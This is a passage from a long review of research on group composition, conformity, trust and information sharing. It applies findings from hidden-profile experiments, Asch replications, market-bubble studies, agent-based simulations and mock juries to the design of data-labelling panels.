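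A mixed panel in that less favourable position may still be better off than a uniform one. Phillips and Loyd compared the two, using groups of three in which the person with the dissenting view belonged to the social majority. In one study, 112 business students imagined being the dissenter, about half in a group of only business students and the rest in a group that included a medical student. In the other, people held actual discussions, and the social difference was where they came from. Dissenters in mixed groups spoke up with more confidence and persistence, and the groups engaged more with the task. The visibly different member had no special information, so knowledge cannot explain the effect. But greater engagement and confidence do not necessarily make a panel's labels more accurate.

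Together, these experiments suggest that mixed groups do best when the outsider has the unusual information and less well when an insider has it, though perhaps still better than uniform groups. This ranking is an inference, because no single experiment compares all three arrangements on the same task.

### When familiar people do better

Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups of three to solve a murder mystery from Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992). Each group consisted of either three people who knew one another, two acquaintances and a stranger, or three strangers. In some groups every member had all the evidence, while in others each member had several clues that nobody else had.

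When every member had all the evidence, groups of three strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. Groups that included people who knew one another did better when the clues were split among the members. The researchers traced this to strangers combining their separate judgements, while people who knew one another pooled their information.

Three strangers were not the best at pooling clues, as they should have been if strangers always expected one another to know different things and that expectation always led people to share. The result doesn't refute expected difference, because strangers may all look alike and old colleagues may come from different countries. It does suggest that people need some ease with one another before they will volunteer what only they know. Familiarity could then help a panel but work against the benefit of looking different, or the two could combine,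 as in a mixed panel whose members have worked together before.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found more direct evidence against mixed groups. Across nine studies of 565 groups, teams with more similar members shared more information, with a correlation of 0.22. The studies typically measured similarity of function or knowledge, sometimes by asking members how alike they felt, so the correlation provides little evidence about gender or ethnicity as such. But it shows that some kinds of difference are associated with less sharing in practice, so the laboratory finding may not hold for every kind.

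### How much weight the experiments can bear

The evidence on hidden profiles is much stronger than the evidence on expected difference. Dozens of studies have found that groups neglect private information, and the effect is large enough for small experiments to detect. Stasser and Titus found a gap of 83% against 18% in only 56 group decisions.

The benefit of looking different is likely to be smaller, and detecting a smaller effect takes far more groups than psychologists have usually recruited. Each group succeeds or fails as a whole, so three participants yield one result. An experiment needs about 97 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With two conditions and groups of three, that is almost 600 people. Experiments that add another factor, such as whether members first learn what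 they have in common, need even more. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate its size, because only a large estimate can pass the threshold.

The experiments that favour expected difference also come from a small group of researchers. Phillips wrote or co-wrote all four of the studies from 2003 to 2006 described here. Neale co-wrote two of them, as well as the murder-mystery experiment with familiar and unfamiliar members, and worked with Phillips on a later experiment with newcomers to student groups. Such overlap is normal in a young line of research, but it means that the four studies share methods and assumptions. A positive result from an independent team that fixed its analysis in advance would add more than a fifth study in the same style.

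Research on gender does not yet show whether men and women share more information when they work together. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* combines nine hidden-profile studies by one team, but it concentrates on decisions that people made individually.

### Private knowledge in a labelling panel

In a laboratory hidden profile, experimenters give group members different sheets of facts, whereas labellers usually all look at the same scan or message. In this respect, a labelling panel resembles the condition in which three strangers solved the murder mystery best. Each labeller's private information is what they know from experience, such as a gang's choice of words, or what they happen to notice, such as dust on a camera lens.

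How often panels face hidden profiles therefore depends on the items. When a fracture is clear, labellers have nothing to pool. When a message is full of local references, the relevant knowledge may be spread among several labellers, and a vote without discussion could be unanimous and wrong. This knowledge is also harder to share than a printed clue. A participant in an experiment knows that each line on the sheet is evidence, but a labeller may not realise that a half-remembered phrase is relevant to the item. Expecting others to know different things may prompt her to explain what she has noticed, but it can't prompt her to report something she hasn't connected with the message.

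Panels that confer online face further limits. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, found that in online discussions with up to 32 participants, people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. *Differences are different*, on racially mixed and mixed-gender decision teams, reports that combining knowledge mattered more to decision quality when teams communicated by text, while sharing it was equally important in either medium. A mixed panel that settles its disagreements in a comment thread may write down the gang's phrase, the address and the account's history, and still record "harmless" because nobody connected them.

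## Pressure to agree, and whether a mixed group weakens it

A labeller can understand that a fact changes the label and still vote with the others. People give a group's answer instead of their own for two reasons. In *normative conformity*, they go along to fit in or avoid friction, but privately keep their opinion. In *informational influence*, the others' answers persuade them. If labellers answered privately, only the persuaded ones would still give the group's answer.

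The evidence that people conform less in mixed groups comes from psychology experiments, mostly with students.

### What a withheld vote costs

Suppose A and B have marked a chat message "harmless", and C can see their votes. C thinks it is a threat, but she marks it "harmless" too because she doesn't want to be the awkward one. The label is the same either way, since A and B would have outvoted her. But the tally is now three to nil instead of two to one, so nobody has a reason to look at the message again.

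Copying other members' labels does most damage in a panel that discusses only the items on which its members disagree. The retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues worked this way, but they couldn't copy because they graded separately first. Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions, are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority is wrong on 216 of every 1,000 items. If they vote separately, all three are wrong on 27 of these, and they discuss the other 189, where someone can argue for the right label. If C votes last and always joins A and B when they agree, 90 of the wrong labels are unanimous and are never discussed.

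In a larger panel, the label itself gets worse. Suppose five such labellers vote one after another, and the last three follow whenever the first two agree. The majority is then right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% when they vote separately. That drop is small, but all five now agree on a wrong label for 9% of items instead of 0.2%. Anyone who treats a unanimous vote as a sign that an item is easy will be wrong far more often than they expect.

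C may also have changed her mind for a good reason. If all three are equally skilled, and A and B judged independently, there is a 70% chance that they are right and she is wrong. Her new vote is then a sensible guess, but it still makes the tally misleading, because readers will count three separate judgements when there were only two. Her reason matters more when choosing a remedy. Anonymous voting protects a labeller who fears disapproval, but it doesn't stop one who has seen the earlier votes from following them because she believes they are right.

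### Asch's experiments and a recent replication

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. Each participant sat among six to eight people who were secretly working for the experimenter, and heard most of them give the same wrong answer first. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on these trials, so most of their answers were still right. A 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average of 25% wrong answers across 44 close replications.

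Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern. Each participant answered fifth in a group of six, and the other five were confederates who gave a wrong answer on six of the ten lines. Participants were wrong on those six lines 33% of the time, from 10% on one line to 47% on another. They made almost no mistakes when the confederates were right, so the lines were not too hard to judge.

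About half the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and they were wrong 25% of the time. Payment can't improve people's eyesight, though it may make them look more carefully, so some of the unpaid participants probably knew the right answer but gave the wrong one. The errors that paid participants still made are harder to interpret. They may have felt that a franc wasn't worth the embarrassment of disagreeing, or the group may have persuaded them.

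Researchers usually separate compliance from acceptance by letting some participants answer in private after hearing the group. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* criticises this method for comparing different people, which is less sensitive than comparing the same person's public and private answers. The participant also answers in private while everyone else speaks aloud, and this odd arrangement may itself affect the answer.

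Paying people for accuracy may even increase conformity on difficult items. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people tried to identify someone they had seen while two confederates gave wrong answers. A reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but raised it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and other studies of payment disagree with one another. The pattern makes sense if people who care about being right rely on others when they can't see the answer for themselves, as a labeller might with a blurred X-ray.

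The Bern participants also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. A panel deciding whether a message is offensive has no outside fact to correct it, and could therefore reach near-unanimity mainly because of who spoke first.

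All of these participants were students tested among strangers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether friends would put more pressure on one another to agree or find it easier to disagree. This matters for panels whose members work together for months.

### Why people like oneself may be harder to contradict

Phillips and Loyd give several reasons why similarity should increase the pressure to agree. People expect those who resemble them to agree with them, so disagreement is an unpleasant surprise. They also care more about the approval of similar people and use their opinions to judge what is correct. Finally, a dissenter in a mixed group can easily explain the disagreement by pointing to at least one visibly different member, which a dissenter in a uniform group can't do.

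Their first study tested the emotional part of this account by asking business students to imagine being the dissenter. In the scenario, two colleagues rejected the student's choice of market for a heart scanner. On a nine-point scale, students expected more agreement from another business student than from a medical student (5.9 against 4.7), and said they would be more surprised if the business student disagreed (4.9 against 3.5). On average, they expected to feel more irritated in the uniform group than in the mixed one (4.0 against 3.0), but said they would voice their opinion equally in both.

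In the second study, Phillips and Loyd observed 87 undergraduates working in groups of three to choose a company to buy. In mixed groups, some students lived on the north side of campus and some on the south; in uniform groups, all lived on the same side. One member received information that pointed to the best company, and the other two received information that pointed to another. That member always shared a side of campus with at least one of the others. The researchers dropped eight of the 29 groups because someone had not formed the intended opinion, which left ten mixed groups and eleven uniform ones.

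Dissenters did 46% of the talking in mixed groups and 30% in uniform ones; an equal share would be a third. They also felt more accepted in mixed groups, scoring 7.8 out of nine compared with 5.6 in uniform groups. Mixed groups talked for about 13 minutes and uniform groups for about eight. Yet only five of the 21 groups chose the best company, and mixed and uniform groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed even a large gain in accuracy. It supports the claim that dissenters speak more freely in mixed groups, but does not show whether the other members listen to them.

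Phillips and Loyd name two further limits that bear on labelling panels. First, in a group of five, a dissenter might face two people like herself and two unlike her, all in agreement. That majority may look more credible than one from a single social group, so a mixed panel could make dissent harder. Second, living on one side of campus carries no status, whereas gender and ethnicity often do, and people may find it easier to dismiss the opinion of someone with lower status.

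Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 version of Asch's experiment by Ušto and colleagues, in which political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

### Conformity in racially mixed groups

Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*, replaced the lines with a task closer to labelling. Each White participant judged college applications in a group of four, where the other three members were confederates who routinely endorsed clearly worse applicants. Some groups were all White and others were racially mixed. Members were not allowed to discuss the applications, so they could influence one another only through their choices.

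Apfelbaum and Gaither report in Entrepreneur's *Research Shows When Groups Are Diverse, Individuals Are Less Likely to Go Along* that participants conformed less in mixed groups, at a rate of about 20%, compared with 30% in all-White groups. They say the rate in mixed groups was lower still in their later studies. One of these took place online, where participants saw only avatars of the other members, so tone of voice and body language could not have been the cause. Another added a mixed group with one other White member, and participants in it also conformed less than those in the all-White group.

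In the three-person panel described above, if C goes along with the other two in 30% of the cases where she disagrees with them, 46 wrong labels in every 1,000 are unanimous and so are never discussed. If mixing the panel cut that rate to 20%, the number would fall modestly, to 40. Hiding the earlier votes would cut it to 27. On these figures, hiding the votes removes about three times as many of these errors as mixing the panel, and it works whoever the members are. A weaker urge to conform could matter more in open discussion, where members have to hear one another.

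The experiments also leave it unclear which kind of influence fell. Gaither and colleagues report evidence that White participants in all-White groups were more likely to reconsider their first decision after learning what the others had chosen, which sounds more like being open to persuasion than hiding an opinion. Participants in the mixed groups may have felt freer to disagree, or they may have given less weight to the judgement of people of another race. Either would produce the same results, but the second would be a poor basis for a panel.

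The confederates' choices were also clearly inferior, so disagreeing with them was always the better choice. In a real panel the majority is often right, and a labeller who is harder to sway will sometimes hold on to a mistake. Apfelbaum and Gaither themselves warn that the result does not prove that diversity improves decisions in general.

Every participant was White. Gaither told The Duke Chronicle, in *Racial diversity makes individuals less likely to conform, study finds* (2017), that diversity usually means something very different to people who are not White, and that she was not sure the result would replicate with them. In a panel with one Black and two White members, the finding therefore applies only to the White members. It is not evidence that the Black member will find it easier to dissent, and she may find it harder.

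### An outsider joins the group

None of these experiments showed that mixed groups reached more right answers together. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) tested this with a murder mystery that had one correct solution. Their participants belonged to fraternities and sororities, American university social clubs whose members often feel strong loyalty to their own house.

Each student first studied the clues alone for 20 minutes and picked a suspect. Three students from the same house, the *old-timers*, then had 20 minutes to agree on an answer. Five minutes into their discussion, a fourth student joined them, either from the same house (the in-group) or from another one (the out-group). The researchers also varied how many old-timers had picked the same suspect as the newcomer (none, one or two), which made six conditions in all.

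In *Diverse Teams Feel Less Comfortable — and That's Why They Perform Better*, Rock, Grant and Grey (2016) report that 60% of groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect in the mystery, compared with 29% of groups joined by another insider. These figures exclude groups whose original members already knew the answer.

According to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider*, the presence of outsiders changed how the old-timers behaved. The outsiders did not bring better ideas, nor did they necessarily ask harder questions, hold new information or defend a minority view more stubbornly. This is a fairly pure example of the elaboration pathway, because the outsiders' knowledge can't explain the gain.

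The researchers' explanation centres on the old-timer who agrees with the outsider. Suppose A, B and C are colleagues from one country, and D, from another, joins them to label the message about the lovely weekend. A already thinks it is a threat, while B and C think it is harmless. D says "threat". A now sides with a stranger against two friends, and doesn't want them to think he has switched loyalties. To show that he is relying on the evidence and not following D, he explains in detail that the same account threatened someone last month. B and C want to settle the disagreement with their friend, so they examine his reasons. If D had been another compatriot, A would have felt more comfortable agreeing with D and had less need to explain himself.

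Two reports fit this account. Scientific American's *For Best Results, Mix It Up* reports that the experiment's effect was strongest when the newcomer agreed with some of the old-timers but not all. An earlier version of the work, *The Pain is Worth the Gain* by Liljenquist, Phillips and Neale (2003), reports that allies of out-group newcomers felt less socially validated but performed well.

The account also explains a result of the campus experiment, where the outsider in each mixed group agreed with one insider against the other. Phillips and Loyd found that this pair mentioned facts from the case about 17 times per discussion, compared with 10 in uniform groups. They suggested that the insider in the pair may have felt uneasy about siding with someone different and so worked harder to reconcile the opinions.

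If this is right, a mixed group does not simply weaken the pressure to fit in. A argues carefully because he still wants his friends' approval, and the outsider's agreement puts that approval at risk. The same unease could instead lead someone in A's position to drop his view to avoid standing with D, and the panel would lose his evidence. In the experiment this evidently didn't happen often enough to cancel the gain, but the old-timers had already picked a suspect on their own, so they had a definite answer to defend. Labellers who hear the others' views before forming their own may behave differently.

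Membership of a student house is also different from nationality or ethnicity, and the outsider's late arrival made their difference from the group hard to miss. Members of a panel that starts work together may notice such differences less.

A newer experiment included newcomers who did know something useful. Silicon Canals reports a June 2026 study by Phlegar and colleagues, in which two people chatted online for five minutes before a third joined them to choose among four applicants for a pilot's job. Across 370 teams, 28.7% chose the right applicant when one of the original pair held the crucial facts, but only 15% did when the newcomer held them. So an outsider may make insiders argue more carefully and still have trouble getting her own facts heard. A panel that recruits someone for her special knowledge would need to guard against this, even if its other members have known each other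 only briefly.

### Feeling effective and being right

In the fraternity and sorority experiment, groups with an outsider were right more often than groups of insiders, but they were less confident in their answer, thought they had worked together less effectively and enjoyed the discussion less. BYU News' *Hire a Dwight Schrute for a better-performing team* quotes Liljenquist as saying that the teams that felt least effective were the top performers.

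*Rethinking the Baseline in Diversity Research*, by Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson, adds a finding from the same experiment. In mixed groups, members who had named the right suspect were more confident than those who had named the wrong one, while members of uniform groups tended to be highly confident either way. The original paper did not report this comparison, so it deserves less weight than a planned test would. But the finding matters for labelling because developers sometimes discard labels that a panel is unsure about. Doing so would remove many errors from the mixed groups' labels and few from the uniform groups'. Weighting labels by confidence would be worse still, since it would favour the uniform groups where they were wrong.

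Apfelbaum and colleagues argue that being in a uniform group may make people too sure of themselves. To separate this effect from any self-doubt caused by diversity, they ran an online trivia task in which White participants believed they had two teammates. Some learned that both teammates were White, and others that one was Black and one Asian. Two control groups learned nothing about their teammates' race. Each member contributed equally to the team's score, so a participant who claimed extra credit for success, or blamed teammates more for failure, was mistaken. Participants in the all-White teams did this more than those in the mixed teams, and most of the gap came from the all-White teams. The researchers call the test preliminary, and it measured credit and blame, not accuracy on the task.

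Outside observers misjudge groups too. Rock and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which business students read the transcript of a team discussion next to photographs of four White men, four Black men, or two of each. The students saw more personal conflict in the mixed team, although all of them had read the same transcript, and were less willing to give it the extra resources it had asked for. An organiser who sits in on panel meetings may see friction in a mixed panel that she would overlook in a uniform one.

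Rock and colleagues go further and say that diverse teams produce better results because the work is harder. The fraternity and sorority experiment can't establish that, because the researchers changed who joined the group without separately varying the discomfort. Dissenters in the campus experiment felt more at ease in mixed groups, and those groups were not measurably more accurate. An uncomfortable panel may be arguing about the evidence or merely getting on badly, and its members' ratings of the meeting won't show which. To measure a panel's accuracy, an organiser has to include some items whose right answers are already known.

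## Checking what others say: trust, preparation and premature consensus

In the earlier example, C thought the chat message was a threat but voted "harmless" to fit in. People can also stop believing a correct opinion. Suppose A, who grew up in the same town as C and trained with her, calls the message harmless. C remembers that the account threatened someone last month, but she assumes A has checked this and found an explanation, so she now believes the message is harmless.

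C's mistake comes from in-group trust. Studies that Fazelpour and Rubin cite in *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry* attribute this trust to people judging members of their own social group more competent or more worth listening to. C therefore doesn't look up the account's history, and nobody else does either because the panel now agrees.

Suppose A and C are each right 70% of the time, judge independently, and disagree about an item that is equally likely to be a threat or harmless. The chance that A is right is 50%. If C believes that A is right 90% of the time, she will put that chance at 79% and give up her own answer. If an equally skilled outsider, D, disagrees with her and she believes he is right only 55% of the time, she will put his chance at 34% and ignore him. In both cases she relies on how much she trusts the other person and doesn't compare the claim with the evidence.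 Critical assessment requires that comparison, and trusting someone less does not replace it.

### Traders who accepted inflated prices

Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, tested whether people trust the decisions of their own ethnic group too readily. They used artificial stock markets, in which a bubble forms when traders keep paying far more than a stock is worth. In a laboratory, researchers know a stock's true value exactly. For example, a stock that pays an average of 10 cents in each of ten rounds and nothing afterwards is worth 100 cents at the start and 50 cents with five rounds left.

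The researchers recruited 180 people in South East Asia and North America with backgrounds in business or finance, and randomly assigned them to 30 markets of six traders. In 16 markets, everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group, while the other 14 each had at least one member of a minority. Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles* gives the example of a market with five Chinese traders and one Malay trader.

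Traders sat together in a waiting room, where they could see who else was in their market, and then went to separate cubicles. Everyone received all the information needed to work out the stock's true value. Each trader answered ten pricing questions alone, to measure their skill before anyone could influence them. They then traded for real money over ten rounds, and their screens showed every bid, offer and sale but not who made it.

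Before trading, the mixed and uniform markets were almost equally good at pricing. During trading, prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% better, a difference of about 0.3 at both sites on a measure where 1 means a perfect match. Traders in uniform markets were also more likely to accept offers, especially those well above the true value, and their markets crashed harder when the bubble burst.

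Levine and colleagues' explanation is that traders in uniform markets had too much confidence in one another's decisions. By confidence they mean trust in another person's judgment, not a belief that the person is kind or honest. A trader who sees someone pay 80 cents for a stock worth 50 may conclude that the buyer had a good reason, and so pay 80 cents too. On this account, the presence of minority traders made everyone more careful, even if those traders knew nothing special.

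Ethnic diversity in the markets seems mainly to have prevented a loss of accuracy. Prices in the mixed markets were more accurate than the traders' separate answers beforehand, while prices in the uniform markets were less accurate. Apfelbaum says in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the drop in the uniform markets was the more prominent effect. Similarly, discussion could make a uniform panel less accurate than a simple vote of its members.

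The evidence is weaker on whether members of uniform groups make the same mistakes, which is the question that matters most for labelling. Errors were more alike in the uniform markets, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). The researchers also inferred trust from behaviour instead of measuring it. Traders may pay 80 cents for a 50-cent stock because they expect to resell it for 90, and they may find it easier to guess what people like themselves will pay. This would produce bubbles in uniform markets even if traders did not trust each other's judgement, but it could not happen in a labelling panel, where labels cannot be resold.

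*Hidden figures* points out that traders knew the make-up of their market but not who had made each bid. They could not single out the minority trader's offers to discount, and with five Chinese traders and one Malay, most offers would have come from Chinese traders. So if greater care explains the result, traders must have taken more care over everyone's offers. But panel members usually know who said what, so they could doubt the outsider while trusting one another as much as before.

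### Objections and failed replications

In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma (2014) found the theory plausible but the evidence unimpressive. Varma objected that no market consisted only of minority traders, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of mixing traders from the effect of having minority traders present. Members of a minority who choose to study finance might be unusually talented. Varma also noted that the uniform markets in South East Asia priced more accurately than the mixed ones in North America, which suggests large differences between the groups of people.

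The test before trading partly addresses this, because it found no difference in skill between the mixed and uniform markets. But it measured whether people could price a stock, not how willing they were to gamble on a rising price. If minority traders were more cautious, one of them could have steadied a market of six. All-minority markets would have shown whether that was so.

Levine and colleagues designed the North American study as a replication of the Asian one, and the similar results at two different sites make the findings more credible. An independent replication would be stronger evidence, because other findings from this kind of market have often failed to replicate. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 results from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 results that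 were originally significant, only three replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of the original size.

FORRT's *Do experimental asset market results replicate?*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the four retested studies, and Levine and colleagues' study is not among them. The closest retested finding was that markets with a larger share of women have smaller bubbles, and it failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Thar SHE Blows?*. Gender and ethnicity could work differently, so this doesn't refute the result on ethnicity. But an effect this large from 30 markets has probably been overestimated, even if it is real.

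The result may also differ in a labelling panel, because traders compete and profit from one another's mistakes, while labellers have to settle on an answer together. Levine and colleagues suggest that the confidence that harms a market may help groups that depend on cooperation, and that friction can make collective decisions harder. Traders also saw only prices, whereas panel members can explain their reasons. The experiment is most like a labelling website that shows each person others' earlier labels, without names or comments.

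### Preparing to meet someone different

Checking can begin before anyone speaks. *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration* (Loyd, Wang and colleagues, 2013) examined how thoroughly people think through the information and both sides' views when they expect to discuss a decision with someone who disagrees. The study used pairs so that no one could be outnumbered.

In the first experiment, 26 women at an American university expected to work with someone from either their own social group or a different one. The researchers analysed what each woman wrote in preparation and measured how much she cared about forming a good relationship with her partner. The women prepared more thoroughly for a partner from a different group, which the researchers attributed to weaker concern with getting along. They argue that people who expect to meet someone like themselves put some of their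 attention into keeping the meeting friendly, and that examining a disagreement closely could spoil it.

The first experiment alone can't show that concern for the relationship causes poorer preparation, because something else could affect both. In the second, the researchers therefore varied that concern at random, as well as the partner's group, and concluded that it did contribute to poorer preparation. In the third, mixed pairs who disagreed prepared more than uniform pairs and, as a result, did better on a decision task. Levine and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Sommers, Warp and Mahoney, in which students who expected a racially diverse discussion reviewed the material more thoroughly beforehand.

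Steel and colleagues attribute such findings to expected difference, since someone who assumes a partner knows other things has more reason to prepare. Loyd and colleagues' design favours their own explanation, because all their participants were preparing for a disagreement and so even those with a similar partner had reason to expect a different view. But participants may still have expected a stranger from another group to have different reasons, so both explanations could be partly right.

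Which explanation is right affects how to run a panel. If expected difference is the cause, organisers could tell members of any panel what each of them knows that the others don't. If concern for the relationship is the cause, a panel of old friends from several countries may prepare no better than one from a single country.

This research fits panels whose members grade alone before discussing, like the retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues, because members can prepare after learning of a disagreement and before discussing it. A colleague's identity can affect that preparation only if the specialists know who disagreed with them. Loyd and colleagues limit their claim to complex decisions and accept that close relationships may help with production tasks. Labelling thousands of clear images is probably more like a production task.

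### A simulation of trust and conformity

Experiments on small groups rarely last long, and people of different backgrounds may reason differently in ways the researchers haven't measured. In *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, Fazelpour and Steel avoided both problems by using an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple agents follow fixed rules. Their agents belong to different identity groups, but identity is unrelated to knowledge, and all the agents reason the same way.

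Each agent has two options, such as two treatments for a disease, and doesn't know which works more often. It counts successes, *α*, and failures, *β*, for each treatment and estimates that treatment's success rate as *α* / (*α* + *β*). In every round, it tries the treatment with the higher estimate several times, then updates its counts with its own results and those of its *neighbours*, the agents it shares information with.

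In the model, trust is a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. An agent counts results from its own identity group in full and multiplies results from the other group by *w*. Suppose an agent has counted five successes and five failures for treatment X, so it estimates X's success rate at 50%, and it estimates treatment Y's at 40%. A neighbour from the other group then tries X ten times and, by bad luck, sees only two successes. If *w* is 1, the agent's estimate for X falls to 7/20, or 35%, and it switches to Y. If *w* is 0.1, the agent counts the neighbour's results as only 0.2 successes and 0.8 failures. Its estimate falls to 5.2/11, or 47%, and it keeps trying X.

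This matters because agents never try a treatment they currently consider worse. If early bad luck leads all of them to abandon X, nobody produces the results that could change their minds, even if X is better. Lower trust between groups slows the spread of misleading results, which gives some agents time to collect more evidence.

Conformity affects what agents do without changing what they believe. An agent chooses the treatment with the highest value of *u*:

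*u* = (1 − *κ*) × (estimated success rate) + *κ* × (own-group neighbours who chose it last round ÷ all neighbours)

Here *κ* is the strength of the pressure to conform. Suppose *κ* is 0.02 and an agent puts X at 51.5% and Y at 50%, while all five of its neighbours chose Y. If all five belong to its own group, *u* is 0.505 for X and 0.510 for Y, so the agent chooses Y against its own estimate. If two of them belong to the other group, *u* for Y falls to 0.502 and the agent chooses X. The two outsiders reduce the pressure even though they also chose Y. Fazelpour and Steel use this effect to represent the finding that the mere presence of outsiders makes people conform less.

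They found that diversity can help through both routes, but only in certain circumstances. When agents trust their own group more than the other, a mixed community is less likely to settle on the wrong option. Conformity is generally harmful, but diversity offsets part of the harm when the pressure to conform is weak and comes from the agent's own group.

### Speed against reliability

Agents with lower trust are less easily misled, but they learn more slowly because they discount accurate results as well as misleading ones. Steel and colleagues describe the same trade-off in an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Communities where everyone shares results with everyone else can find the truth faster, but they are more likely to agree early on something false.

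Which side of the trade-off matters more depends on how much time a panel has. A group that writes labelling guidelines over several months can keep two interpretations open while it gathers evidence. Three radiologists with five minutes per image don't have time for that, and if they discount each other's observations, they may end up with less information.

The simulation also suggests that a panel could gain the same protection in other ways. Zollman got it by limiting who shared results with whom, without any social groups. A uniform panel could get it by hiding members' first labels from one another. Kummerfeld and Zollman showed in 2015 that limited communication has an advantage only if agents never test the option that looks worse. If panel members sometimes deliberately examine the rejected answer, limiting their communication would help less.

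### When like associates with like

In Fazelpour and Steel's main case, everyone shares results with everyone else. In larger communities, people tend to have more contact with others like themselves, which researchers call *homophily*. Fazelpour and Rubin built on the same model to study the effects of homophily. They simulated communities of 10 to 80 agents choosing between options that succeed 49.9% and 50% of the time, a deliberately hard problem. They made agents up to eight times likelier to have links within their own group than outside it, while keeping the total number of links the same.

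Without pressure to conform, agents who favoured their own group (homophily) ended up right about as often as those who did not, and they learned faster. Agents who shared results with only some of the others did better in the long run than those who shared with everyone.

Pressure to conform reversed this. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a correct, unanimous choice among 40 agents with weak pressure (*κ* = 0.004). Agents either trusted everyone fully, trusted neighbours according to how often they had made the same choice, or trusted the other identity group at a tenth of full weight.

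| Links within own group | Full trust | Trust by shared choices | Trust by shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 89.9% | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Twice as likely | 79.7% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Eight times as likely | 60.0% | 63.1% | 45.5% |

An agent whose neighbours are mostly similar to it faces more pressure to conform and rarely hears from the other group, and distrust makes it discount the little it hears. The two identity groups then often settle on different options. So distrust can divide a community in which people mostly keep to their own group, even though it protects one in which everyone shares results with everyone.

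Trusting those who had made the same choices softened the effect of conformity, because an agent could then learn from an outsider who agreed with it. In small groups without pressure to conform, however, this kind of trust was more divisive than trust based on identity. With ten agents, 32% of runs ended in opposing camps, compared with 4% when trust depended on identity, because agents with few neighbours soon listened only to those who agreed with them.

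A panel of three or five that discusses every item together is closer to a community in which everyone shares results. A pool of a hundred online labellers with separate chat groups by language is closer to a divided community, and may gain little from its diversity if each group settles its answers internally. Keeping to one's own group can still help a minority with a better answer. In the model in *Challenging the consensus*, where trust plays little part, a minority struggles to spread a better solution when the group is large and people conform, but does better if its members agree from the start. Two labellers who both recognise the gang's phrase might therefore benefit from comparing notes before the full panel discusses the item.

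### How far the simulations carry over

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. Fazelpour and Steel gave their agents no differences in knowledge or reasoning linked to identity, so such differences can't have helped the mixed communities. No experiment with people can exclude them so completely. Simulations also let researchers study combinations that would be expensive to test with people, such as homophily together with conformity.

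The model can't show that people behave like its agents, or how strong trust and conformity are in a real panel. Fazelpour and Rubin take some confidence from the similarity between Fazelpour and Steel's results and those of experiments. This is weak support, because Fazelpour and Steel built the experimenters' explanations into the model's rules. The formula for conformity, for example, assumes that outsiders reduce the pressure to agree. A better test would check a prediction that nobody built in, such as the harm distrust does in communities where people keep to their own group.

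The assumption that groups distrust each other equally also matters. Fazelpour and Rubin describe a 2022 model by Wu in which only one group distrusts the other. The distrusted group ends up better informed because it uses everyone's evidence, but the community as a whole does worse. A panel in which two senior members discount a junior member from a minority is closer to Wu's case than to equal distrust.

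The biggest difference between the simulations and labelling is that the agents see whether each attempt succeeded, while labellers seldom find out whether a label was right. Extra time helps the agents because it brings new results, but a labeller who distrusts a colleague's answer gains nothing by waiting unless she goes back to the image or asks for the colleague's reasons. The agents can do neither, so the simulations cover only how much weight people give to one another's evidence, and leave out the questioning that could help a panel find the dust on the lens.

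## Juries as a test of the whole process

A trial jury resembles a labelling panel that discusses its items. Jurors see the same evidence, talk it over and choose one of a few answers, such as "guilty" or "not guilty". Jury Learning, a method for training models on chosen labellers, takes its name from juries.

In a mock jury, volunteers decide a staged or filmed case, so researchers can record the whole discussion and look for all the effects that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga expect of mixed groups. If members expect each other to differ, they should bring up more of the evidence. If they feel less pressure to conform, they should be more willing to raise awkward points. If they assess what is said more critically, they should leave fewer mistakes uncorrected.

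Unlike most labelling panels, juries spend a long time on one case, usually have to agree unanimously, and must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks a defendant is 65% likely to be guilty should vote "not guilty", whereas a labeller who is 65% sure that a message is a threat will normally mark it as one.

### The Michigan mock juries

Later research on mixed juries builds mainly on an experiment by Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*. He recruited 200 people aged 18 to 78 in Washtenaw County, Michigan, 121 of them while they were on jury duty and the rest through newspaper advertisements. He formed 29 juries of six, 15 with four White and two Black members and 14 with only White members. He avoided juries with a single Black member because a lone minority member is more likely to keep quiet and give in, so the results may not hold for panels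 with only one minority member.

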